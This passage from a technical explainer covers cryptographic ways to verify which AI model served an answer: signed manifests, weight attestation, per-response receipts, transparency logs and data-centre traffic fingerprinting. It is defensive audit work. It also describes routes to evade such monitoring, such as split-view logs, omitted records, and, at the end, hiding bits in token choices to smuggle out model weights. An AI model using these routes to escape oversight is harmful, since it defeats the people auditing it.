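Temperature and top-p control how random the choice of each token is. The last row links the manifests into a sequence, so a customer can see the previous configuration. At 10 million requests a day, this one document would cover 70 million answers.

The fallback entry contains the hash of M-medium's manifest, so the provider has to finish that manifest first. This works only if the fallback rules never form a loop. The rules in Anthropic's *Fallback credit* don't form one. Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 can fall back to Opus 5 or Opus 4.8, Opus 5 can fall back only to Opus 4.8, and Sonnet 5.5 only to Sonnet 5.

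### Tying the manifest to the bytes on disk

A provider could sign an accurate list of hashes and then load different files. Remote attestation alone does not close this gap, because it measures the software present when a TEE starts, and the server reads the weights from disk afterwards. Tinfoil built Modelwrap, an open-source tool, to extend the measurement to the weights. It works in five steps:

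1. Modelwrap downloads the model from Hugging Face at one exact version, compares the files with Hugging Face's checksums, and arranges them in a standard layout so that anyone can repeat the process.
2. It packs the files into a read-only disk image.
3. It divides the image into 4 KB blocks and builds a Merkle tree over them. The root, 32 bytes long, is the public commitment to the weights.
4. Tinfoil puts the root on the kernel command line, the list of options that the operating system receives as it starts. The hardware measures this line, so the attestation report covers the root before the server has read any weights.
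5. Whenever the inference engine reads a block, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity hashes the block and follows the tree up to the root. If the result doesn't match, the engine gets a read error instead of the data.

Anyone can run the first three steps on a public model and compare the resulting root with the one in the attestation report. The engine needs no changes because the check runs in a layer below it.

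Tinfoil reports that the tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the image, which matches the arithmetic. A 32-byte hash for each 4,096-byte block adds 1/128 of the original size, and the upper levels bring the total to 1/127, or 0.79%. Packing Kimi K2, at 554 GB, took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. Loading a model from a fast disk with nothing already in memory took about 80% longer with the checks on. These timings are the vendor's own. The slowdown occurs mainly when a server starts. Once the weights are in the graphics processor's memory, the model answers at full speed.

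Once the engine has read the weights, dm-verity no longer checks them. It guarantees which bytes the engine read, and the TEE's memory protection guarantees that nobody altered them later. The engine could also convert the weights to a lower precision after reading them, so the measurement has to include the engine and its launch options.

An outsider cannot rebuild the image of a secret model, so the root shows only that the provider is serving the same weights as before. That would still help a customer who suspects an unannounced change, or a safety auditor who has examined the weights behind a particular root.

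### Signatures on model files

Before a model is served, model-file signing lets whoever downloaded it check that the files are the ones the publisher released. In the scheme by Meiklejohn and colleagues, the publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google and receives a certificate, typically valid for about 10 minutes, for a new signing key. The publisher then signs the model's hash, and Sigstore records this in a public log. Signing adds about half a second to the hashing time. The downloader hashes the files again and checks the signature offline, which takes about 6 milliseconds more.

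The format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) puts a single signature over a list of file hashes, which can cover configuration files, tokenizers and datasets as well as weights. The signature protects a hospital that downloads an open model against a tampered copy. It also helps against an attacker who steals the publisher's account, but only if the publisher watches the log for signatures it did not make.

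A customer of a hosted API gets much less from the publisher's signature, because it does not show that the provider loaded the signed files. Tinfoil also notes that whoever controls the host machine could alter the disk after the check, which is why it verifies every read. A provider can use both methods by checking the publisher's signature first and then packing the same files with Modelwrap. But the publisher signs hashes of files while Modelwrap commits to a disk image, so an auditor cannot compare the two values directly and has to rebuild the image to connect them.

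Publishers may also not bother to sign their models. Hugging Face has long offered a simpler form of signing, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research that found fewer than 2% of models on the platform used it. They propose signing models by default when publishers upload them.

### Signed manifests for tool calls

Software that lets a model act as an agent through outside tools needs a record of the model's requests to those tools. Many agents reach their tools through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a signed manifest for every tool call. In the paper's example, a model requests the analysis of a financial log, and the manifest holds the request's number and task, the model's name, the tool, the permitted actions (read and analyse),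 the policy that applies, and a timestamp with a 300-second window.

The system encodes the manifest in canonical form, checks it against the policy, and signs it only if every rule passes. It verifies the signature before the tool runs and then adds the manifest to a log. An attacker who captures a signed call cannot reuse it after the window closes or change "read" to "write" without invalidating the signature.

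The reported tests are weak evidence that this works in practice. The system rejected more than 98.7% of invalid manifests, and verification took at most 9.4 milliseconds on small devices, but the workloads were synthetic. The table of experimental settings has placeholders such as "specify actual value" for the temperature and number of runs. The threat model also assumes that nobody has compromised the software running the model, so it does not cover a dishonest provider.

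An agent needs both a tool-call manifest, which authorises one action, and a serving manifest, which describes a standing configuration. The tool call identifies the model only by name, and a hash of the serving manifest would be better. The list of available tools belongs in the record of each request, because it can change too fast for a weekly document. Since 30 October 2026, customers of OpenAI's Agents API have been able to replace the whole list during a session, with some changes taking effect at the next model call.

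### How a manifest goes wrong

The most common fault in a manifest is likely to be omission. Sharif's deployment record ties a signing key to a model name, a weight hash and a hardware report, but has no field for adapters, the tokenizer, the engine, sampling defaults, the system prompt, filters or fallback. The faulty Kimi K2 setup on vLLM had the right weights but an incorrect chat template, so a vendor could have signed an accurate record of this kind for it.

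Even a manifest with a field for adapters can become out of date. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves without changing the base files. Some engines can load or switch adapters without restarting, so a manifest written at start-up may soon be wrong. Modelwrap would not necessarily prevent this, because dm-verity checks only the disk it guards, and an engine that may also read from another folder or the network can load an adapter from there. The safer design lists every permitted adapter by hash, has the engine refuse all others, and names the adapter in the record of each answer. The code that enforces this refusal then has to be part of the attested software.

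Other settings can change after signing in the same way. Suppose the example provider signs its manifest on Monday, and on Tuesday an engineer lowers a filter's sensitivity through a central service from which the running servers read their settings. The signature still verifies, but every answer for the rest of the week refers to a configuration that is no longer in use. To prevent this, each server can recompute the manifest's hash from what it has loaded, at start-up and after every settings change, and stop answering if the hash doesn't match a signed manifest.

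The check has to run on each server because a large fleet rarely has a single configuration. If a change takes an hour to reach every machine, the example provider answers about 417,000 requests during that hour, some under the old settings and some under the new. Both manifests have to be valid for that hour, and each answer has to identify the one that applied. A single manifest for the whole fleet would have been false for every request misrouted by Anthropic's routing bug of August 2025, whereas manifests computed on each server would have differed immediately.

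## Signing each response: receipts that tie a request to its output

A manifest can cover 70 million answers, so a hospital disputing one of them also needs a receipt for its own request. A receipt is a signed statement that ties one request identifier to one output and one claimed model or manifest. The provider sends it with the answer, so the customer holds the evidence from then on.

### Building a receipt

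Suppose the hospital sends a question about a drug dose to the example provider's M-large through a reseller. The receipt might look like this, with invented hashes cut to eight characters:

| Field | Entry | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange identifier | 6f0e91c4, a random value from the hospital | Reusing an old answer |
| Request digest | 3ab85d17 | Altering the question on its way to the provider |
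| Output digest | c95e20fa | Altering or shortening the answer on its way back |
| Manifest | a41f6c08 | Claiming later that "M-large" meant another configuration |
| Time | 7 October 2026, 14:03:11 UTC | Passing off an old receipt as a new one |
| Key identifier | provider-2026-10 | Signing with a key that the provider has withdrawn |
| Signature | 64 bytes | Changing any field above |

The exchange identifier prevents replay attacks, in which someone reuses a genuine signed message where it doesn't belong. Without it, the reseller could buy one answer to a common question, save it with its receipt, and give it to every later customer who asks the same question. The request digest would match each time because the questions are identical, but the saved receipt would not contain the new random identifier that the hospital drew for this request. Flores (2026), in *The AIRP Provenance Seal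 and Serving Register*, explains that the customer has to choose the identifier because, if the provider chose it, the customer could not tell that it came from someone else's exchange.

The request digest allows the hospital to detect changes to its prompt. A reseller that can read the traffic could add "recommend our partner's products" to the prompt and forward it under the hospital's identifier. The provider would honestly answer the altered prompt and sign the response, so the hospital would receive a valid signature. To detect the change, the hospital must keep its own copy of the request, hash it and compare the result with the signed digest.

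The key identifier lets a provider hold several keys and replace them, but it should only select among keys that the checker already trusts. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) describes a small receipt format that includes the public key. A forger could sign a false receipt with a new key and include the matching public key, and a checker that trusted the included key would accept it. Chueayen therefore requires the checker to compare the included key with one it obtained elsewhere.

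The encoding can also be a weak point. If the signed fields are lines of text, one program could read a model name containing a line break as one field while another reads it as two, and both would accept the signature. Flores therefore bans line breaks in the fields.

The receipt in the table takes about 190 bytes in a compact encoding. For the example provider's 10 million answers a day, that is 1.9 gigabytes, about a tenth of the space the answers take up.

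### Two drafts from 2026

AIRP, short for Accountable Inference Reputation Protocol, is one of several proposals for a common receipt format. Another, Tsyrulnikov's *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (2026), is meant for models that run inside a TEE. Both are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and neither is an adopted standard. The AIRP draft dates from 7 August 2026 and expires on 8 February 2027. It replaced *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (2026), which Flores had posted four days earlier under the design's previous name. The current AIR draft, which the IETF lists as work in progress, dates from 5 July 2026 and expires on 6 January 2027. Rival formats include Chueayen's and the one in En Nakhai's *The Crovia Seal* (2026).

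| Field | AIRP seal | Attested Inference Receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's random value | Required for customers who intend to check | Optional |
| Request | Hash of the request body | Hash of the request |
| Output | The signature covers the output itself | Hash of the output |
| Model | A registered name | A name, a version and a hash of the model files |
| Time | When the provider signed | When the answer was complete |
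| Key | A label that points to a key in a public register | None; the checker gets the key separately |
| Hardware | None | Hash of the attestation report, and measurements of the software |

A third-party auditor can verify the signature on an Attested Inference Receipt without seeing the model's answer, but needs the answer's full text to verify an AIRP seal.

Neither draft has a field for a manifest of the whole served configuration. A provider using AIRP could put the manifest's hash in the model name, but it would have to register a new name whenever it changed a setting. A provider using AIR could put the hash in the free-text field for the model's version. Chueayen's format records whether the provider allowed or blocked a request but has no field for the output, so it could not settle the hospital's dispute over what the answer was.

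### AIRP's register and policy

Flores models AIRP on email, where a receiving server can check a message's signature against keys that the sender's domain publishes. In AIRP, a registrar signs and publishes a register with one entry per provider. Each entry lists the provider's authorised endpoints (the web addresses where it serves models), its public keys, the models it may serve, and its policy on signing.

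The customer's software looks up the entry of the provider it meant to contact, even if the seal names a different one. Otherwise, another party with a valid entry could answer in the provider's place, and its seal would pass. Someone who stole the registrar's signing key could still write a false entry containing new keys. To prevent that, each provider can publish a hash of its keys under its own domain name, which the registrar doesn't control. Copies of the register also expire, with one hour the recommended limit, so nobody can rely for long on an entry the registrar has revoked.

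The policy field has two values, "all" and "none". If a provider declares "none", a missing seal doesn't indicate a problem. If it declares "all", the customer's software must treat a missing seal as a failure. Without such a declaration, an attacker could delete the seal, and the answer would look like one from a provider that never signs. The policy covers only answers that reach a customer, so it would not expose gaps in the provider's archive. Detecting those gaps requires a log that outsiders can check.

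AIRP also lets a reseller pass on the original provider's seal. Flores considers a router that uses a cheaper model than the one the customer asked for. If the router sends no seal, the customer's software reports a failure wherever the policy is "all". The router can't forge a seal without the provider's private key. If it passes on the genuine seal, that seal names the cheaper model. The customer's software still has to compare this name with the one it asked for, because the draft's check only confirms that the provider is registered to serve the model. If the request contains the model's name, the request digest can also indicate the switch, because the router would have had to change that name.

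All this is still a design. Flores has published open-source checking software, with a mock provider to test it on, but there is no working public register. As of August 2026, Flores knew of no provider that signed its responses.

### Signing an answer that is still arriving

Many services stream their answers, sending text as the model produces it, so the provider cannot sign the complete answer before it starts sending. AIRP therefore uses two signatures. The pre-seal arrives before any text and covers the provider, model, identifier and request digest. The customer's software can use it to reject the wrong provider, an unregistered model or a withdrawn key before showing any text. The terminal seal arrives after the last piece of text and covers the same fields plus the text. The software must refuse any text that arrives later, since no signature covers it.

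The terminal seal covers less of a streamed response than a customer might expect. Each provider must state which parts of its stream the signature covers, and the draft offers two ready-made definitions for common API formats. Both cover only the assistant's text, not tool calls or reasoning, so a reseller could change an agent's tool call from "read" to "delete" without invalidating the seal. A provider can publish a broader definition. If a response is not streamed, the seal covers its whole body.

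Fallback in the middle of an answer also causes a problem, because the pre-seal and the terminal seal must name the same model. If a safety classifier stops M-large halfway and M-medium finishes the answer, an honest terminal seal naming M-medium would fail the check. The provider could name M-large in both seals, but that would be misleading. A name that refers to a manifest containing the fallback rule would be accurate, but it would not show whether the switch happened.

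Guan handles streams with a chain of hashes. Leaving out some fixed labels, the chain is

chain₀ = H( r ‖ e ) and chainᵢ = H( chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ ),

where r is the hash of the customer's request, e is the hash of the request as the provider ran it, and Hᵢ is the hash of piece i together with its position. The provider signs the last value. Adding, removing or reordering any piece changes that value. The provider can also sign checkpoints along the way, so a customer whose connection drops after 300 of 500 tokens may still hold a signed record of the part up to the last checkpoint.

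Guan's chain covers tool calls because it hashes each piece in full, but it breaks if a gateway merges two pieces. An AIRP terminal seal stays valid after a merge because it covers the joined text.

### The Attested Inference Receipt

The software that serves the model inside the TEE signs this receipt. Besides the hashes of the model files, request, response and attestation report, it contains the time, a unique receipt number, the running time in milliseconds and the peak memory use. The receipt has 16 required fields and 2 optional ones. Tsyrulnikov puts a typical receipt at under 1 KB, so the example provider would produce at most about 10 gigabytes of receipts a day.

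One required field is a sequence number, which should rise by one with each receipt. Tsyrulnikov makes the field informational only and forbids checkers to rely on it as evidence that a receipt is fresh. The serving software can write any number in the field, and the count starts again whenever that software restarts. An unbroken run of numbers also doesn't prove that every receipt is present, because a provider could withhold the last thousand receipts before a restart without leaving a gap.

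Tsyrulnikov sorts all 18 fields by how a checker could confirm them, which is unusually candid for a specification:

- Twelve rest entirely on the word of the serving software, including the time, the model's name and the sequence number.
- Four can be compared with something the checker already has, such as its own copy of the request or a known hash of the model files.
- Two become meaningful only once the checker has validated the hardware's attestation report.

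A matching model hash in a receipt does not show which model ran, since anyone can compute the hash of a public model's files and copy it into a receipt. To connect the hash to the model that ran, a checker has to link the signing key to attested software and establish how that software loads its weights.

### Gateways that change the message

Software between a customer and a model often changes messages for legitimate reasons, so the digests no longer match. The hospital's gateway might add an instruction never to repeat patients' names, the provider's gateway might fill in a default temperature, and a filter might redact a phone number from the response.

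AIRP tolerates changes to the request but not to the output. If the request digest differs, the customer's software reports that somebody modified the request but can still attribute the answer to the provider. The signature fails if a gateway redacts one word of the answer.

Guan gives the customer more control by letting them choose a hash of the whole request, of everything except certain fields, or of certain fields only. In the last case, the hash also records which of the chosen fields were absent. If the hospital selects "messages" and "tools" but sends no tools, a gateway cannot add any undetected.

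For larger changes, Guan proposes signed transformation chains. Suppose the hospital's request has the hash r₀. The process then runs as follows:

1. The hospital's gateway adds its privacy instruction, which gives a request with the hash r₁, and signs a statement that it turned r₀ into r₁.
2. The provider's gateway fills in the defaults, which gives r₂, and signs a statement that it turned r₁ into r₂.
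3. The model answers r₂, and the provider signs the hash of its original output, o₀, together with the hashes of the request.
4. A filter redacts a phone number, which gives o₁, and signs a statement that it turned o₀ into o₁.
5. The last gateway checks these statements and signs a final one that contains them all.

The hospital can compute r₀ and o₁ from its own copies. It then checks every signature and confirms that each statement starts with the hash that ended the previous one. It does not need to see r₂ or o₀.

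The chain identifies who changed the message, but it does not show that the change was reasonable. A gateway that signs "redact phone numbers" could have replaced the entire answer, and its signature would still be valid. If the provider kept o₀, a court could compare the two texts and hold the gateway to its statement. When a gateway rewrites a streamed answer, the customer can verify nothing until the stream ends, because Guan does not allow checkpoints after a rewrite.

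The checks are fast. In Guan's prototype, verification took a median of 0.50 milliseconds for a plain answer and 0.95 milliseconds with two signed changes to the request. These times come from a single machine with a simulated provider, so they are weak evidence of performance across a real network.

### Checking the hospital's receipt

When the answer about the drug dose arrives, the hospital's software checks the receipt in seven steps:

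1. It finds the provider's entry in the register and takes the key called provider-2026-10 from it. The key is still in use.
2. It verifies the signature over the other fields.
3. It confirms that the identifier is 6f0e91c4, the value it sent.
4. It confirms that the time is close to the answer's arrival. AIRP recommends allowing 300 seconds either way.
5. It hashes the answer and gets c95e20fa, as in the receipt.
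6. It hashes its saved request and gets 3ab85d17, as in the receipt.
7. It fetches the manifest with the hash a41f6c08, checks its signature, and confirms that it describes M-large and was valid on 7 October.

If the receipt contains 91d7e3b0 as the request digest and every other check passes, the provider signed that digest and most likely received a different request from the one the hospital sent. The reseller may have tampered with the prompt, or the hospital's own gateway may have added its privacy instruction. The hospital can ask each of them for the text it forwarded and hash it. If the gateway's version gives 91d7e3b0, the gateway made the change. The failed check is not evidence that the provider used the wrong model.

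Other failures have their own innocent and dishonest explanations:

| Failed check | Innocent explanation | Dishonest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No receipt, though the policy is "all" | A server failed to sign | Somebody removed the receipt |
| Invalid signature | A gateway reformatted the answer | Somebody altered the answer or a field |
| Wrong identifier | A shared cache returned another customer's answer | A replay attack |
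| Time too far from arrival | A wrong clock | A replay attack |
| Stream ends without a final signature | The connection dropped | Somebody cut the answer short |
| Manifest out of date | The provider forgot to renew it | The provider is hiding a change |

Software that reports all of these as "invalid" would lose useful information. Flores insists on a separate result for a stream that ends early, because otherwise the software would tell a user with a bad connection that the provider is an impostor.

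### Guessing a short prompt from its hash

A receipt contains only an unsalted hash of the prompt, but anyone who sees the receipt can use the hash to check a guess at the prompt. A hospital that gives its receipts to an auditor or a log could therefore reveal its prompts. Suppose its software always sends the same sentence with a patient's date of birth and one of 2,000 diagnoses filled in. A century has about 36,500 dates, so there are about 73 million possible prompts. A computer that computes a million hashes per second could try them all in just over a minute. Short answers such as "yes" are even easier to guess.

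As in a commitment, a salt prevents this. The hospital draws a random 128-bit value and sends it with the request, and the provider signs

SHA-256( salt ‖ request ).

An outsider would now have to guess one of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ salts as well.

The salt must stay out of the receipt, or anyone who reads the receipt can include the salt in each guess at the request. Guan mixes a random value from the customer into the request hash, but the provider then repeats that value in the signed statement. This salt still prevents an attacker from preparing a table of hashes in advance or noticing that two customers sent the same prompt. Tsyrulnikov suggests salting with either the customer's random value, which also appears in the receipt, or a value that the issuer withholds. Only the withheld value protects the request from guessing by others who can read the receipt. AIRP's request digest has no salt.

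Keeping the salt secret makes checking harder, because an auditor who has the request but not the salt cannot recompute the hash. Chueayen accepts the same trade-off for a hash that outsiders cannot reproduce because it is made with a secret key. The hospital can preserve secrecy and still allow checks by choosing the salt itself and disclosing it only to people who need to check.

### A valid signature on a false claim

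Every check on the hospital's receipt could pass even if a cheaper model wrote the answer. The provider's own software fills in the manifest field, so the provider could run M-medium, enter a41f6c08 in that field and sign the receipt. The valid signature would show only that the holder of the key made a claim, not that the named model ran. Chueayen's draft contains a sample receipt with the model "gpt-4o", the outcome "ALLOWED" and a valid signature. The receipt is test data, and its signature would verify even if no model had answered anything.

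Flores concedes this limit but replies that signing makes lying riskier for the provider. A provider can deny an unsigned claim, but a signed one gives the deceived customer lasting evidence. If the example provider substituted M-medium on 5% of its requests, it would sign 500,000 false statements a day and could not recall any of them. This deters a company with a reputation to lose or a contract to honour, but the deterrent depends on three things that the signature does not supply.

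A receipt's claim about which model ran must be precise enough that it could be false. A name that covers several versions is too vague for this, so Flores recommends a separate name for each fixed set of weights. Using the hash of a manifest is stricter still.

Someone also has to discover that a receipt is false, and AIRP has no mechanism for that. A customer who receives 500 tokens of plausible text has no reason to suspect the accompanying receipt. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as attested hardware or a repeat run of the same request.

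Finally, the provider must not be able to disown its signature. When a provider retires a key normally, AIRP keeps the older seals valid. When a provider reports a key stolen, every seal made with that key fails, whatever its date, because a thief could have backdated new ones. Flores admits that an outsider cannot tell a real theft from a false report. A provider facing a lawsuit could therefore claim a theft to invalidate the hospital's evidence. The hospital's best protection is to check each receipt on arrival and save the result, along with the copy of the register used for the check.

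## Signing in batches and keeping a log that cannot be quietly edited

A provider that signs every answer can still rewrite its archive. It holds the signing key, so a month later it can sign a different version of a record with the old date. A customer who kept the original receipt could expose the change, but an auditor who sees only the archive could not. To prevent undetected changes, the provider has to hash its records soon after making them and give the hash to someone outside the company. The usual way is to build a Merkle tree over a batch of records and publish the signed root.

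### Three signing schedules

If the example provider signs each response, it makes 10 million signatures a day, or about 116 per second. An ordinary processor core can make thousands per second with a common scheme such as Ed25519, so signing takes little computing power. The signatures take up 640 megabytes a day. Each customer has evidence as soon as the response is complete.

If the provider signs one batch per minute, it makes 1,440 signatures a day, and each batch holds about 6,944 records. A tree with 13 levels can hold 8,192 records, so the provider can show that a record belongs to a batch by supplying 13 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 416 bytes. An hourly batch holds about 416,667 records and needs 19 hashes per record, or 608 bytes.

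The provider could also sign once per configuration period, signing the manifest for 7 to 14 October and using each request's timestamp to assign it to that period. This commits the provider to the configuration it claims, but not to any of the 70 million outputs. It could commit to the outputs too by signing a root over the whole week's records when the period ends, but this would delay the signature on some records by up to a week.

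| Schedule | Signatures | Proof for one answer, besides any signed root | Longest wait for evidence of the output | Time in which the provider can rewrite its archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every response | 10 million a day | One 64-byte signature | None | Unlimited, unless customers keep receipts |
| One-minute batches | 1,440 a day | 13 hashes, 416 bytes | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Hourly batches | 24 a day | 19 hashes, 608 bytes | 1 hour | 1 hour |
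| Weekly period, manifest only | 1 a week | None | There is never any | Unlimited |
| Weekly period, with a root over all records | 2 a week | 27 hashes, 864 bytes | 1 week | 1 week |

The windows in the last column assume that the root leaves the provider's control as soon as the batch closes. With hourly batches, an employee could read a complaint at 14:20 and alter the record from 14:03 before the batch closes at 15:00. One-minute batches leave a person almost no time for this, though software could still do it.

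Batching is useful mainly because it lets outsiders keep their own copies of the roots. A day's 1,440 roots take up 46 kilobytes, so a university or a rival company could store them for years at almost no cost. Batching doesn't save space if every customer wants a proof. Ten million proofs of 416 bytes would take up 4.2 gigabytes a day, more than six times as much as individual signatures.

The provider can also combine the schedules by sending the hospital a signed receipt at 14:03:11 and including that receipt in the batch that closes at 14:04:00. The hospital gets its evidence immediately, and within a minute the provider can no longer change its own copy. This combination adds little overhead to signing each response and is the best choice for most providers.

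### Inclusion and consistency proofs

If each minute has a separate tree, a provider could discard a whole batch whose root nobody had saved. A transparency log closes this gap with a single tree that only grows. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines two kinds of proof for such a log.

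An inclusion proof is the list of hashes that connects one record to the root, as in the batches above. Unlike a basic Merkle tree, the log puts a zero byte in front of each record before hashing it, and a byte with the value one in front of each pair of hashes. Without these bytes, someone could pass off a pair of hashes from inside the tree as a record.

A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log still contains every earlier record, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the log had three records yesterday and has seven today. Write hᵢ for the hash of record i, h₁₂ for the hash of h₁ and h₂ together, and h₅₆₇ for the top of the subtree over the last three records. The two roots are

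R₃ = H( h₁₂ ‖ h₃ ) and R₇ = H( H( h₁₂ ‖ H( h₃ ‖ h₄ ) ) ‖ h₅₆₇ ).

The log supplies h₁₂, h₃, h₄ and h₅₆₇. The checker computes R₃ from h₁₂ and h₃ and compares it with the root saved yesterday, then computes R₇ from all four hashes and compares it with today's root. If the provider had altered the second record overnight, h₁₂ would have changed, and no single value of h₁₂ would produce both roots.

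A consistency proof for a log of n records needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes. After a year the example provider's log would hold 3.65 billion records, so a proof would take at most 33 hashes, or 1,056 bytes. An outsider who checked the log every minute would receive about 1.5 megabytes of proofs a day.

A Certificate Transparency log first returns a signed promise to add a certificate within a set time, called the maximum merge delay. It may also show visitors a version of the tree as old as that delay. Laurie and colleagues point out that a bad certificate can therefore be in use for twice the delay before anyone can find it in the log. Someone who holds a promise can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the log can't produce one, the promise is signed evidence against it. Valsorda explains that clients of newer transparency logs check inclusion proofs instead of promises.

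### A general log for signed statements

Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) extends the idea from certificates to any signed statement. The Internet Engineering Task Force published its architecture as a proposed standard in June 2026, and IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, the working group's status page, lists a companion programming interface as still in editing. In the design by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, a separate organisation runs a transparency service. The example provider could use one as follows:

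1. It signs a statement that contains the root of the latest one-minute batch and the hash of the current manifest.
2. The service verifies the signature and applies its registration policy, the rules on which statements it accepts. The policy is itself an entry in the log, so auditors can check later that the service followed it.
3. The service adds the statement to its log.
4. It returns a signed inclusion proof. SCITT calls this proof a receipt, but it is a different document from the provider's receipt for an answer.

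The service must add a statement to its log before it releases the proof, so no one has to rely on a promise to add it later. It can process several statements together, and the provider can register the same statement with more than one service. Birkholz and colleagues also allow a statement to contain only the hash of a large or sensitive document, so the service doesn't need to receive the model's answers.

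A provider may prefer to run its own log. An August draft by Mih (2026) describes a log that an operator runs locally, usually with digests of signed records as entries. The operator sends out only checkpoints, which are signed statements of the log's size and state, and outside parties compare each with earlier ones. With one checkpoint per minute, this protects about as well as registering every batch root.

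### Showing different logs to different people

A provider that runs its own log could keep two versions, one for the hospital that includes the record of the disputed answer and one for the auditor that omits it. Every inclusion proof would be valid in its own version, and each version would grow consistently from day to day, so neither the hospital nor the auditor could detect this split view alone.

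Laurie and colleagues do not solve this problem. They advise treating each log as a trusted third party, and mention "gossip", in which users of the log compare the roots they have seen, as a subject of research. Gossip works only if users who saw different versions of the log compare roots with each other.

Many newer logs use witnesses instead. A witness is an outside party that remembers the last checkpoint it saw, asks for a consistency proof with each new one, and signs the new checkpoint only if the proof is valid. The specification *tlog cosignature* has clients verify a quorum of these signatures before they trust an inclusion proof. The cosignatures can accompany the proof, so the hospital can check them offline, and a hostile network cannot prevent this check by blocking access to the witnesses.

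Suppose there are five witnesses and a client requires signatures from three. Two conflicting checkpoints would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness refuses to do. If the client requires four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to cheat, but the log would stall whenever two were offline. The hospital and the auditor must also rely on the same five witnesses. If the hospital trusted one group and the auditor another, the provider could show each group a different log.

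Witnesses do not check whether the records are true, so five honest witnesses would still sign a checkpoint over 10 million false receipts. transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* explains that a witness for a log of device software could not tell whether the logged software was legitimate, and that other checkers have to check that.

### Records that never enter the log

Omission is harder to detect than alteration. If a provider never logs the requests for which it substituted a different model, every proof is still valid and every witness still signs, because no earlier version of the log contained the missing records. The four main remedies all rely on information from outside the log.

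The provider can number its records so that missing ones leave a gap. A single count for the whole service is weak, because the provider can number only the records it intends to keep. A separate count for each customer is better. If the hospital's receipts run from 1 to 1,043 and the log holds only 1,040 of them, three are missing. A customer whose receipts jump from 1,041 to 1,043 also knows that something went wrong. An auditor with access to the accounts can also compare totals. A provider that bills for 10 million answers but logs 9.5 million has to explain the difference.

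**Receipts held by customers.** A customer with a signed receipt can ask for its inclusion proof. If the provider cannot produce one after the deadline, the customer has the provider's own signature on a record that the log lacks. Only a few customers need to do this. If the provider omits a fraction p of records at random and customers check n receipts, the chance of finding at least one omission is

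1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 5%, 100 checks a day across all customers would have only a 0.6% chance of missing the problem. But the provider may learn which customers never check and omit only their records. To prevent this, customers can give their receipts to an auditor, who doesn't reveal whose receipts are being checked until the check begins.

An auditor can test the log by buying access through ordinary accounts, sending requests and checking the receipts against the log. By the same formula, 59 test requests give a 95% chance of detecting a 5% omission rate, and about 3,000 are enough for a rate of 0.1%. The requests cost little, but the method works only if the provider cannot distinguish them from normal traffic. No number of test requests will reveal a targeted omission, such as the removal of only the hospital's record, but the hospital's own receipt will.

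**Recording at the boundary.** Outsiders can record everything that leaves the data centre, so the provider no longer decides what enters the record. This is by far the strongest remedy and the hardest to install.

### Recording all traffic at the data-centre boundary

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose such a system for governments that want to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. They would put a gateway device on every link between the computing cluster and the outside world, usually at a point where the traffic is no longer encrypted. The system works in five steps:

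1. The device rewrites any part of a packet's header that could carry a hidden message, such as port numbers, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either.
2. The random values for this rewriting come from both sides. Each commits to a value before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.
3. A processor hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends only the hashes to the auditor.
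4. A passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre, gives the provider a copy of that signal. The provider can thus confirm that nothing except the correct hashes is leaving. Both sides can record the time at which each hash arrives.
5. Later the auditor picks a hash, and the provider must send the matching data to a secure facility, which recomputes the hash and can rerun the work.

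Neither side has to trust a processor that the other built, which matters when the parties are rival states. A provider that deleted an awkward answer could not produce the data that was hashed.

The size of the groups determines how much the auditor must store and how much work each check takes. Hashing every packet separately lets the auditor check a few words at a time but produces a huge number of hashes to store, while one hash a month takes almost no storage but means repeating a month of work to check it. A group can also end partway through an answer. In an example by Cankaya and colleagues, each packet holds one token and each hash covers 150 packets, so one hash covers an answer of 120 tokens and the first 30 tokens of the next. The provider therefore needs an index of which answers went into which hash.

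Their worst-case estimate assumes that 100,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips produce 200 million tokens per second, with each token wrapped in about 200 bytes of formatting and hashed separately. In a year, the auditor would receive 200 petabytes of hashes and the provider would have to keep 1,260 petabytes of data. Hard drives for the provider's data would cost about €22.5 million, which they estimate is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. That price excludes servers, power and backups, but hashing tokens in larger groups and compressing the data could cut the volume by orders of magnitude. The example provider, at 58,000 tokens per second, would need about 365 terabytes a year, or roughly €6,500 of drives on the same assumptions.

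Hashing each token separately would also reveal the text, because an auditor who knew the formatting could try each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover up to about seven tokens of meaningful text from a hash within a month. They suggest sending at least 10 tokens per packet or hashing about 100 packets together.

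The largest remaining leak is in the answers themselves. Reruns of a model do not match exactly, which leaves room to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At that rate, someone could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips in under three days. This matters to a government looking for hidden work, but not to a customer who only wants a complete record of answers.

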